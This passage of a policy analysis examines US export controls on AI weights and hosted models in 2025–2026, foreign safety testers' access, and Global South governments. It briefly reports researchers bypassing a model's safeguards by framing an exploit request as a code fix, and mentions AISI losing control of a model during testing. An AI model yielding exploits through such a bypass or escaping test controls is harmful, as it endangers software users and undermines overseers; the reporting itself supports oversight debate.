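The rule gave them no exception for safety testing either, although the Commerce Department had just encouraged other countries to do more of it. In November 2024 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo spoke at the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which the United States had helped to set up. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* lists the speech among its public statements on the rule. Kenya and Singapore were founding members of the network,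 but two months after the meeting the department left both off its list for weights. Singapore's safety institute would have needed a licence and faced a presumption of denial, while a Belgian company with a secure data centre could have received a copy without one.

A later American rule took a different approach to chips for the United Arab Emirates. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE*, government agencies there, including the defence ministry and the armed forces, can generally receive advanced chips without a licence. Two Emirati AI companies have the same right, but theirs lapses after 270 days. American officials evidently don't always consider a foreign government a riskier customer than a company.

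### Does the sorting hold up?

The middle tier consisted of every country that was neither one of the 18 partners BIS had named nor under embargo. It included India and most of Africa, but also Switzerland, Poland, Israel and Singapore. A few African states, such as Libya, Somalia and Sudan, were in the embargoed tier. BIS placed countries in the middle tier by default and didn't claim to have found that each was careless.

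The United States already had other lists of countries that it trusted with sensitive exports. Under an older exception called Strategic Trade Authorization, exporters can send many controlled items without an individual licence to a first group of close partners, and a narrower range of items to a second group. BIS barred the use of this exception for weights. The older groups don't match the new list:

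| Place | Older trusted-export group | Treatment of its entities for weights in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | First | Exception |
| Taiwan | Second | Exception |
| Switzerland | First | Presumption of denial |
| Poland | First | Presumption of denial |
| India | First | Presumption of denial |
| Israel | Second | Presumption of denial |
| Singapore | Second | Presumption of denial |
| South Africa | Second | Presumption of denial |
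| Kenya | Neither | Presumption of denial |

India had joined the first group in 2018, so the United States trusted it with a wider range of sensitive goods than it did Taiwan. The 2025 diffusion rule reversed their positions. Poland is a NATO ally that hosts American troops.

The list included only ten of the European Union's 27 members, although all of them apply the same EU regulation on exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. Germany, which was on the list, therefore has much the same law against diversion as Poland, which was not. Each country enforces the regulation itself, and some may do it badly, but BIS offered no evidence about that.

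A supporter of the list could cite concerns about surveillance and smuggling to explain some of the exclusions. In 2021 the United States blacklisted the Israeli spyware company NSO Group. Singapore is a major trading hub, and in early 2025 its prosecutors charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. These concerns are fair, but a busy port makes chips easier to smuggle and is little evidence of whether a government agency can protect model weights. The rule used the same list for chips and weights, and the list probably suited chips better.

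BIS had reason to start with fewer countries than usual, even if a few deserving ones had to wait, because losing weights is more dangerous than losing most exports. That still wouldn't explain which countries it chose. The list also didn't limit the number of copies, since any number of organisations in the 18 partner countries could have held the weights, provided their facilities were secure.

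### Supporters and critics

Most of the public argument was about chips. Anthropic supported the rule in April 2025, partly because it thought smuggling was helping China obtain advanced chips, but it wanted BIS to let middle-tier countries with well-protected data centres buy more chips through agreements between governments. That would have made a country's treatment depend more on its security, though the proposal concerned chips and not Anthropic's model weights.

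The European Commission objected on the day BIS announced the rule. Two of its senior members argued that the EU worked closely with the United States on security and was an economic opportunity for it, not a security risk. Nvidia said the restrictions would do nothing to improve American security. Nvidia had an interest in selling more chips, and Anthropic had an interest in keeping them from its Chinese rivals.

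Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that countries in the middle tier would turn to China for their AI. The complaint is partly commercial, but it also concerns security, since the United States can't set conditions for a Chinese data centre. The warning is much stronger for chips than for weights, because countries were already buying American chips in large numbers, while hardly anyone was getting copies of closed frontier models. BIS observed that developers kept their most advanced weights to themselves.

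The control on weights would probably have changed little at first, because it mostly forbade something developers were already unwilling to do. Its main value would have been as a safeguard in case a company changed its mind because it was short of money or under pressure from a foreign government.

### Withdrawal

The Trump administration abandoned the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. BIS told its enforcement staff not to enforce it and promised a formal notice of rescission and a replacement rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

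BIS said that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to "second-tier status". In giving these reasons, BIS did not dispute what the Biden administration had said about theft, and it offered no evidence that weights would be safe in the middle-tier countries. The withdrawal therefore does not show whether the security argument for the tiers was wrong.

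The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) has since listed a planned measure called "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion" in its regulatory agenda. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, marks the rule as defunct. But the worldwide licence requirement for weights was still in the federal regulations in June 2026 (eCFR, *§ 742.6 Regional stability*), and the exception for the 18 partners was still there in August (eCFR, *§ 740.27 License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*).

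In the summer of 2026, a developer still formally needed a licence to send a covered model to the Swiss government, and BIS would review the application with a presumption of denial. BIS had said that it would not enforce the requirement, but a careful company would still want that in writing before sending anything, because a non-enforcement policy is much easier to reverse than a repeal.

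## US limits on foreign access in 2026

Under the diffusion rule, people in any country could still have used American models on the developers' servers. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ended this open access for two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Unlike the diffusion rule, the new restriction did not sort countries into tiers. Anthropic needed a licence to let a British official query either model, just as it did for a Russian official or a foreigner on its own staff. Three months later the White House asked developers to withhold new models from one foreign tester, Britain's AISI, until American agencies had tested them.

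### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic had released both models on 9 June. Like the later 5.1 pair, they were the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the stricter version, went on general sale, while Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to some partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that hunt for flaws in important software. By early June about 200 firms, including Apple and Microsoft, had access to Mythos through Glasswing, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

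The trouble began when researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify a number of software vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). For one of these, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit it. The researchers' method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix what was wrong with it, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

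In a letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to get a licence before any export or transfer of the models, including "to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located", and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A "foreign person" is anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States. Lutnick did not explain why he issued the order. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everybody, including Americans.

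AISI lost access while it was evaluating the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It had helped Anthropic attack Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, so the order shut out some of the people best able to judge how serious the bypass was. The British government asked for an exemption, but a source close to President Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*.

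The two sides disagreed about almost everything that led to the letter. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the bypass gave users something like a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the bypass had exposed a few minor, known flaws. Rozenshtein (2026) sets out both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* and calls the facts "murky".

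Later evidence mostly favours Anthropic, though Anthropic produced it. When the company gave the same tasks to less capable models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If that is right, the order didn't delay anyone's access to this particular ability, because a foreign hacker could get it from Kimi K2.7. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter asking the government to drop the restrictions.

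Commerce could answer that one small bypass suggests bigger ones to come. Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities at once. Such a jailbreak would have given the public something close to Mythos 5. This fear is reasonable, but it applies to every developer, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick in a letter whether the capability was unique to Anthropic and whether he had tested all models against the same standard (published by Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026).

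### Can a conversation be an export?

Lutnick relied on two legal powers, described in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Commerce may put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Under the export regulations, BIS may also tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. This notice, which officials call an "is informed" letter, takes effect immediately and without public consultation, and the government doesn't publish it.

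BIS has sent such letters fairly often to companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China. They usually concern specific customers, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes the breadth of this one as unprecedented. The power over military intelligence users is tied to a list of countries, but Lutnick used it to cover every foreigner. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' hacking abilities provide some factual basis for the worry about foreign intelligence services. A worry about Russian intelligence is a reason to restrict Russians, but it is hard to see how it justifies restricting a Canadian programmer or a British civil servant, unless Commerce thought they would pass the model on.

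Treating use of a hosted model as an export was also new. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use was a service, not an export, and all three opinions were still on its website in June 2026. In January the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Lawmakers evidently thought BIS lacked this power, or at least that its power was in doubt. The bill was still pending when Lutnick wrote.

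The letter also invoked the rule on "deemed exports", which covers controlled technology released to a foreigner inside the United States. The rule requires an actual release, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone isn't enough, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes. A Fable user sees answers but not the weights, architecture or source code.

Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, which means training a copy of a model on its answers. If a rival can do this, giving out enough answers comes close to giving out the model. According to the essay in the Harvard Law Review, this reply is weak because of how the regulations treat ordinary software. The deemed export rule exempts the version of a program that a computer runs, even though an expert can reconstruct the source code from it with a lot of work. If the possibility of laborious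 copying doesn't turn a program into a controlled release, it is not obvious why it should do so for a chatbot.

Rozenshtein suggests a more promising theory. The regulations define "technology" as information needed to develop or use controlled items, which include some hacking tools, so an answer explaining how to build one might itself be an export. On this theory, Commerce could control dangerous answers but not harmless ones, such as a recipe Fable 5 gives a French user. To ban all foreign use, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate the two, which was the point in dispute.

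### What a licence rule would mean for foreign testers

The legal theory matters a lot to a foreign government that wants to test a model. The table gives a rough interpretation of when a developer would need a licence to help AISI, depending on what the law covers. No court has ruled on any of these questions.

| What AISI asks for | Law covers only weights | Law also covers dangerous answers | Law covers all access, as Lutnick assumed |
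|---|---|---|---|
| Written briefing | No | Only if it repeats such answers | Probably not |
| Sealed test that reports only a score | No | No | Probably not |
| Hosted access, safeguards on | No | Only if an answer slips through | Yes |
| Hosted access, safeguards reduced | No | Yes, for hacking tests | Yes |
| Inspection of internals | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| Copy of the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |

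On Lutnick's reading, almost everything AISI does would need US permission. Sending its staff to San Francisco wouldn't avoid this, because they would still be foreign persons. Nor would its agreements with developers, because a contract can't exempt a company from a licensing rule. A University of Surrey press release recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other rather than rely on commercial contracts. Those negotiations would at least include the US government, which can block access.

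Timing would be a problem even if BIS approved every application. Pre-deployment testing takes place in the few weeks before a launch, when the developer can most easily fix any problems testers find. A tester whose licence arrives later misses that period. Lutnick explained how to apply, but House members still had to ask him what criteria he would use and how long a decision would take.

The January 2025 diffusion rule would have let a secure British agency hold its own copy of a frontier model without a licence. By June 2026, the same agency could not even exchange text with one.

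### Exemption, withdrawal and lawsuit

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, remained unavailable. That makes some sense if officials were worried that strangers would get round the safeguards, since Anthropic chose who used Mythos 5. But that worry makes the original ban on Mythos 5 hard to explain, because its users already had a version without Fable 5's filters and had no need to get round them.

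The exemption also covered foreign employees of Anthropic and the approved organisations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A French engineer at an approved American company could use Mythos 5 again, but a British tester at AISI could not. Commerce had evidently accepted that foreign nationals pose little danger when a responsible organisation supervises them, but it did not extend this reasoning to organisations abroad. Lutnick wrote that he had considered "diversion risks" and found the safeguards appropriate, and he kept the right to change the list at any time.

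The controls ended on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. In return, the company had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

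Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also refuses more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic says that government researchers at CAISI tested both Fable 5's original safeguards and the new ones, and found both extremely strong.

The dispute left American agencies with more access than before. Anthropic promised them expanded early access to important models and their safeguards, help from its technical staff with the tests, and a large amount of computing power. Foreign partners had to wait. When the controls ended, Mythos 5 was available only to a set of American organisations, and Anthropic was still "coordinating" with the government about the rest. AISI evidently had Mythos 5 again by late July, when it lost control of the model during a test. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, didn't get access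 until September, after months of talks.

Legion LegalTech, a customer in California that makes software for lawyers, employs Canadian developers who work from Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers. It dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a page by its lawyers, Spencer Fane. The court therefore never decided whether a conversation with a hosted model is an export, and Commerce can still make that argument.

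Some European politicians called the order a "kill switch". Christakis disagrees in *The Anthropic episode*, arguing that the order was not a deliberate move against allies and may have been a response, good or bad, to a genuine security concern. The facts fit that view fairly well, since Americans lost the models too. But allies still lost access because the rule did not distinguish them from adversaries, which is not reassuring for a country that depends on that access. Perhaps the fairest criticism comes from a commentary in War on the Rocks, which argues that even good evidence of a danger needs a structured process for checking it and choosing a proportionate remedy.

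### Partner lists and the August framework

The government also began to influence access without issuing orders. In late June the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed to a short, limited preview, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process wasn't optimal.

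In July CNBC reported that this was becoming general practice. Its two sources said Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit government approval for the lists of organisations that get their most capable hacking models, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. One said approvals would go through Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said companies take part voluntarily. Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic’s Most Powerful* quotes the official saying timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

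Both accounts could be literally true, since a company that has just lost its best products for more than two weeks may voluntarily agree to a lot. But Anthropic's announcements fit CNBC's version better, because the company kept saying that it was coordinating with the government over which partners could have Mythos. Officials can add a foreign agency to an informal list more quickly than they could approve it under a licensing rule. However, the list has no published criteria, so an agency that is left off can't find out what to improve.

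The testing framework that the White House finished in August is just as opaque. Officials discussed it with the large developers on 4 August, three days after the deadline in Trump's executive order, but published nothing. The framework applies only to closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). This exempts open models from Meta, Nvidia and Chinese developers such as Moonshot. The exemption is probably meant to help American companies compete.

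Limiting the framework to closed models is odd on the security argument, since developers can still monitor those models and switch them off. Officials might reply that the most capable models are closed, which is true, and that a voluntary American framework can't bind Moonshot. But it could have covered Meta and Nvidia, whose last chance to stop a mistake is a test before they publish a model's weights.

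### The request to hold models back from AISI

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting the UK's AISI test it first. Comparable American organisations did get access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic gave no public reason, but it said in its announcement that the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that the company was working with the US government to add domestic and international partners.

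A likely explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a senior American official gave Politico two reasons for the request. One was to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models. The other was that the developers are "American companies" and that the White House had treated every new frontier model this way.

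That policy is hard to reconcile with earlier practice. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, days before Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, and it had worked on Fable 5 before the June launch. American agencies may have gone first each time, in which case the official was right, but AISI still got its turn before release.

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Mythos 5.1. A Cabinet Office spokesperson avoided criticising anyone, telling ITPro that AISI was still working closely with companies, "including Anthropic", and that no country could tackle these risks alone. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called Anthropic's decision a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI.

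On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request, so developers could again give AISI models before release without upsetting the White House. Two days earlier, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents. The Straits Times presents the reversal as part of a softer US position on international safety work. The administration made and withdrew the request privately, and the public learned of both from newspapers. AISI regained its access, but no published rule protects that access against another such request.

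### Could security justify keeping AISI out?

The theft argument barely supports either measure. AISI was using the models on the developers' servers, so it had no copy to steal. Industrial espionage is less of a concern with Britain than with many countries, because Britain has no frontier model that stolen secrets could improve. Distillation is also a minor concern, because AISI works openly under its own name.

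A control on weights alone would have been easier to defend legally. But Rozenshtein points out that customers never receive the weights, so such a control would instead affect the developer's foreign employees, some of whom may be needed to fix the safeguards.

The misuse argument is more relevant to the June letter. If users could use a bypass to turn Fable 5 into Mythos 5, a temporary halt might have been sensible while Anthropic repaired the filters. But that would have been a reason to halt the model for everyone, because American criminals can use a bypass too. The halt applied to everyone only because Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality. A company that could sort them would have left the model, with the same bypass, available to every American subscriber.

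To apply the misuse argument to AISI, American officials would have needed evidence that Britain meant to use the models for attacks, and none offered any. Britain's intelligence services would like to know about unpatched flaws, but so would America's, and the NSA kept using Mythos while other officials opposed wider civilian access to it. AISI's accident with Mythos 5 in July is a better objection to giving it access. The accident would have justified asking AISI to seal its test environments and watch them in real time, as Anthropic soon asked of all such testers, but not stopping AISI from testing models in other ways. The official who spoke to Politico didn't mention the accident.

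Of the three arguments, only the defenders-first argument could support withholding a model from an experienced ally, and only temporarily. It is roughly what the official said about securing American systems. For it to hold, American agencies must use the time to fix their systems, and giving AISI the model in the meantime must make attackers more likely to exploit weaknesses in those systems before they are fixed. If giving AISI the model doesn't increase that risk, the United States gains nothing by making Britain wait, because both countries can work on the same model at once.

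Commey's formula for the race between defenders and attackers gives a sense of scale. Suppose American agencies get a 30-day head start, the maximum in the executive order, and take a month on average to protect themselves. With Commey's baseline for attackers, the Americans succeed 61% of the time. Now suppose, very pessimistically, that leaks from AISI would halve the attackers' average time. The figure drops to 59%. The head start is so short that attackers are unlikely to catch up within it either way, and most of the failures come from slow repairs. (The formula wasn't designed for leaks, so this is only a rough guide.)

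The harm from keeping AISI out could easily exceed those two points. British and American agencies use much of the same software, so a second capable team looking for flaws probably speeds up American repairs.

A short delay is easiest to defend for tests that use a model with reduced safeguards to look for flaws in current American software. Such tests may produce a list of unfixed flaws, and each government that holds the list adds to the risk of a leak. The United States could reasonably ask AISI to wait a few weeks before running these tests, or to report each flaw to the manufacturer immediately. Most of AISI's published hacking tests use simulated networks and old flaws instead.

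The argument also no longer holds once a model goes on sale. On 22 September, two days before Politico's report, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and AISI had reportedly not been allowed to test them first, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. From then on, criminals could buy access to them. Mythos 5.1 is different because Anthropic never put it on general sale, so a head start for American defenders could last much longer. But a delay meant to let defenders finish their repairs needs an end date or a condition for ending it, and the White House did not give one.

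## Do the arguments justify excluding Global South governments?

Britain could complain about losing access in 2026, but most governments in the Global South had no access to lose. There is no public sign that a developer or an American official ever considered Kenya, for example, for pre-deployment testing and turned it down on security grounds. Nobody seems to have offered it the opportunity. Security concerns therefore probably don't explain why these governments lack access, though a security argument might still justify continuing to exclude them.

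### Who has access to what

Testing a new model to learn what it can do is different from using it for defence. For defence, a cyber agency uses a model to search its own country's systems for flaws, and it can do that with a model other organisations already have.

Very few governments test models before release. After the United States and Britain, Australia probably comes closest. It signed a memorandum with Anthropic that covers joint safety evaluations and sharing findings about what models can do, according to Digital Watch's *Australia and Anthropic deepen AI safety cooperation*. Switzerland, a rich European democracy, has announced nothing like this, so it is in the same position as Kenya on testing.

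Defensive access is wider. In early June 2026 Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the 50 or so already in Project Glasswing. The new organisations came from India and 13 other countries, according to Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*. Of those 13 other countries, 12 had been among the 18 trusted partners in the 2025 diffusion rule, and the other was Switzerland. India was the only one of the 14 countries from the Global South.

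| Country | Standing arrangement to test before release | Defensive access to Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| India | None announced | A few organisations from June 2026, the national cyber agency by November |
| Kenya | None announced | None announced |
| United Arab Emirates | None announced | None announced |
| Switzerland | None announced | Some organisations from June 2026 |

Anthropic chose the organisations on this list by size as well as for security. It wanted organisations where a cyberattack could affect more than 100 million people, and many of those it chose sell products that other companies depend on. A large Indian bank would meet the 100 million threshold, but even Kenya's national power company would not, because Kenya has fewer than 60 million people.

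The explicit security decisions of 2026 didn't single out the Global South either. The June order applied to every foreigner, and the September restrictions affected Britain's AISI, which Anthropic had never before left out of its pre-release evaluations, according to ITPro. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the June order also cut off the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, while some early users, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept the preview version of Mythos. Two weeks later, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that the first exemption went to "trusted" organisations, all of them American.

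Foreign agencies then got access to Mythos one at a time. AISI had it by late July. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, according to The New Indian Express's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). India's agency followed in November. The order matches how close each is to Washington politically, though three cases are weak evidence.

African governments have had different offers. Rwanda signed a three-year memorandum with Anthropic on using AI in education, health and government services, according to *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI*, from Rwanda's Ministry of ICT. Anthropic promised training and technical support for the country's teachers, health workers and public servants. In July 2026 Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to discuss similar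 partnerships, according to Citizen Digital's *Kenya courts global AI firms in push to accelerate digital transformation*. Nyambura reports in *Kenya signs AI deal with Claude to boost public-sector skills* that two months later Kenya signed a declaration with the company covering AI safety and research as well as skills and public services. These agreements mostly treat the two governments as users of AI, which may be what they wanted most, but the governments won't learn from them what the next model can do to their networks.

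### Five questions to ask about a government

If a developer did want to decide on security grounds, it could ask:

1. How well does the government protect secrets?
2. How hard are hostile intelligence services trying to steal from it?
3. Would it pass a model, or what it learned from one, to somebody else?
4. Would it misuse the model itself?
5. Can it test competently?

The answers below are rough, because little is public about how any of these countries guards its most secret systems.

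| Question | India | Kenya | United Arab Emirates | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protects secrets | Mixed record | Known weaknesses | Well funded, hard to judge | Mixed record |
| Target for hostile services | Major | Moderate | Major | Major |
| Might pass things on | Some concern | Little evidence | Serious concern | Little concern |
| Might misuse a model | Some concern | Some concern | Serious concern | Little concern |
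| Can test | Large technical workforce | Some experience, few resources | Strong technically | Strong technically |

Switzerland is worse at keeping secrets than its reputation suggests. Hackers spent more than a year inside RUAG, its state-owned arms company, before anyone noticed in 2016, and stole more than 20 gigabytes of data. In 2023 criminals stole government files from a supplier to the Swiss federal police. India's nuclear power company admitted in 2019 that malware had infected a computer on one plant's office network. Reuters reported in 2023 that Chinese hackers had spent years breaking into Kenyan ministries, which China denied. The United Arab Emirates has fewer known breaches, but its press is also less free to report them.

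A government can hardly be blamed for being a target for spies. India borders China and Pakistan, and Geneva's international organisations attract spies from many countries. In 2021 American officials reportedly persuaded the Emirates to stop construction of a suspected Chinese military facility at a port near Abu Dhabi. But the United States is presumably the biggest target of all, so being a target is weak grounds for exclusion by itself.

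The Emirates do worst on the next two questions. In January 2024 UN experts said there were credible accusations that the country was sending weapons to the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group in Sudan's civil war. The Emirati government denies sending them. In 2019 Reuters revealed that former American intelligence officers had helped the Emirates hack dissidents, journalists and foreign leaders. Three of the former officers later paid to settle US criminal charges.

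The other three countries are less concerning, though none has a spotless record. In 2024 the United States imposed sanctions on 19 Indian companies for supplying Russia's war effort. A committee appointed by India's Supreme Court found malware on five of the 29 phones it examined in a spyware inquiry, and the chief justice said the government had not cooperated. In 2025 the research group Citizen Lab reported that someone had put spyware on Kenyan filmmakers' phones while police held the phones. A parliamentary inquiry found that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993 that the CIA secretly controlled Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged cipher machines to governments around the world. Three Swiss engineers also supplied A. Q. Khan's nuclear network.

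Whitehead (2026) reports in *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* that Kenya appeared in Anthropic's September threat report days before it signed its declaration with the company. A country can appear in such a report because attackers or victims live there, so a mention is weak evidence about its government. Anthropic evidently didn't consider the mention a reason to call off the signing.

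The same threat report has clearer examples of state misuse. People linked to the governments of Mali, China and Iran used Claude for surveillance, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). In Mali, a single consultant to the national security authorities used it to build a system that collects data from the country's mobile operators. Anthropic disrupted the operations it described. Mali's security services would be a poor choice for a testing account, but this example isn't evidence about Kenya's, and the consultant built the system without any special access.

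As for competence, Kenya was the only African member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at its launch in 2024, according to Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*. It later took part in the network's joint tests of public models in several languages, including Kiswahili. India, Switzerland and the Emirates were not members at launch, but they have more engineers and money than Kenya, and the Emirates and Switzerland have built open-weight language models.

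### What the label "Global South" predicts

The "Global South" label does predict some differences in capacity. Poorer governments tend to have less to spend on guarding secrets and fewer people who can test a frontier model. *Claude Mythos and the Global South's AI Governance Dilemma*, an essay in Modern Diplomacy by the Indonesian writer Tuhu Nugraha, cites the World Bank's warning that skills, infrastructure and institutional capacity are uneven in low- and middle-income countries. Without other information about two governments, it would be reasonable to guess that the one in the Global South was less ready to run a complicated hacking test.

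It predicts much less about misuse or passing things on. The Emirates are part of the Global South only in the political sense, as members of the G77 group of developing countries and, since 2024, of BRICS. They are rich, yet they have the worst record of the four on both questions. The United States still lets Emirati government agencies import advanced chips without a licence, so American officials evidently don't find that record disqualifying.

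The "Global South" label is therefore most informative about poor physical security and inexperience, which matter least when the developer hosts the model. Poor physical security is a strong reason not to give a ministry the weights, but a ministry that uses the developer's servers has no weights to protect. Inexperience is a reason to keep a ministry away from autonomous hacking tests, but not from asking a model questions. Misuse is the main worry with a hosted model, especially one with reduced safeguards, and to judge that risk the developer has to look at the particular government.

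A group average is also most useful when checking individuals is impractical, but a developer would have to assess only the governments that ask for access, and could assess the agency instead of the whole state. It would learn more by asking who would hold the login, where the notes would go and whether the agency reports to an intelligence service than by considering the country's region.

### India's negotiations in 2026

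India is a large Global South country with influence in Washington. In the spring, its IT ministry and Nasscom, a software industry body, held meetings to seek access to Mythos. According to Free Press Journal, the government also wanted "sovereign hosting", meaning that the models would run inside India.

The June expansion of Glasswing added fewer than ten Indian organisations. Neither Anthropic nor the organisations disclosed which ones had joined, but some were government agencies, according to Rediff's *Indian Firms Gain Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI For Cybersecurity* (2026). Within days, the Commerce Department issued the order that shut down Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

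India took this up with American officials later that month, at a Washington summit of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to build AI supply chains without China. S. Krishnan, the IT ministry's most senior civil servant, said India couldn't build on a technology subject to "abrupt cut-offs". ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026) reports that India was considering Claude for uses including healthcare and agriculture. A hospital system that depends on a foreign model can stop working if a foreign official orders access cut off.

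Krishnan said the Americans replied that access would not be an issue for "trusted partners" (ANI, *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks*, 2026). He told the South China Morning Post that he had received an assurance that access would not be cut off once provided. *US assures India over AI 'kill switch'* (Seth, 2026) reports that Krishnan understood the American concern to be about how people might use the models, and that he said US officials wanted to review them internally before release. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary for economic affairs, was vaguer, calling the talks sensitive and promising "a gradual measured approach" to releasing Anthropic's models safely for both countries and other trusted partners.

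The assurance India received has some value, but it is limited. It was given in conversation, and the public knows of it from the Indian side. It also covers only access that the United States has already allowed, so it doesn't help a country that never had access. It could even make first access harder to get, because officials have more reason to refuse permission they can't later withdraw.

The request also conflicts with one of the main security advantages of hosted access, the developer's ability to close an account as soon as something goes wrong. A promise never to do so would make every new account riskier. A better agreement would let the developer suspend an agency's access immediately if there were evidence that it had leaked or misused something, but would require notice and a transition period before any cut-off for other reasons. India would then be protected from a sudden cut-off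 if policy changed in Washington, and the developer could still suspend an account whose password had been stolen.

Hosting the models in India wouldn't prevent a cut-off. Anthropic already serves Indian customers from Amazon's data centres in the country, according to Aishwarya Lakshmi T (2026), in *Explained*, so copies of some Claude weights are presumably stored there. But American companies control them and have to obey American orders. Only a copy under Indian control would be safe from a cut-off, and providing one would mean transferring the weights, which carries a risk of theft.

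Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, but India was still negotiating for access to Mythos. On 13 July Krishnan said that access involved a formal process and that US export restrictions remained a hurdle, according to IANS's *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026). This seems to conflict with the reports that Indian agencies had got access to Mythos in June. The June order may have interrupted their access, or Krishnan may have been talking about different agencies.

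### What 60 to 70% of Mythos is worth

While India waited, the government's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, set up a "war room" where staff used other models to look for and fix software flaws. Krishnan called it a dry run for Mythos.

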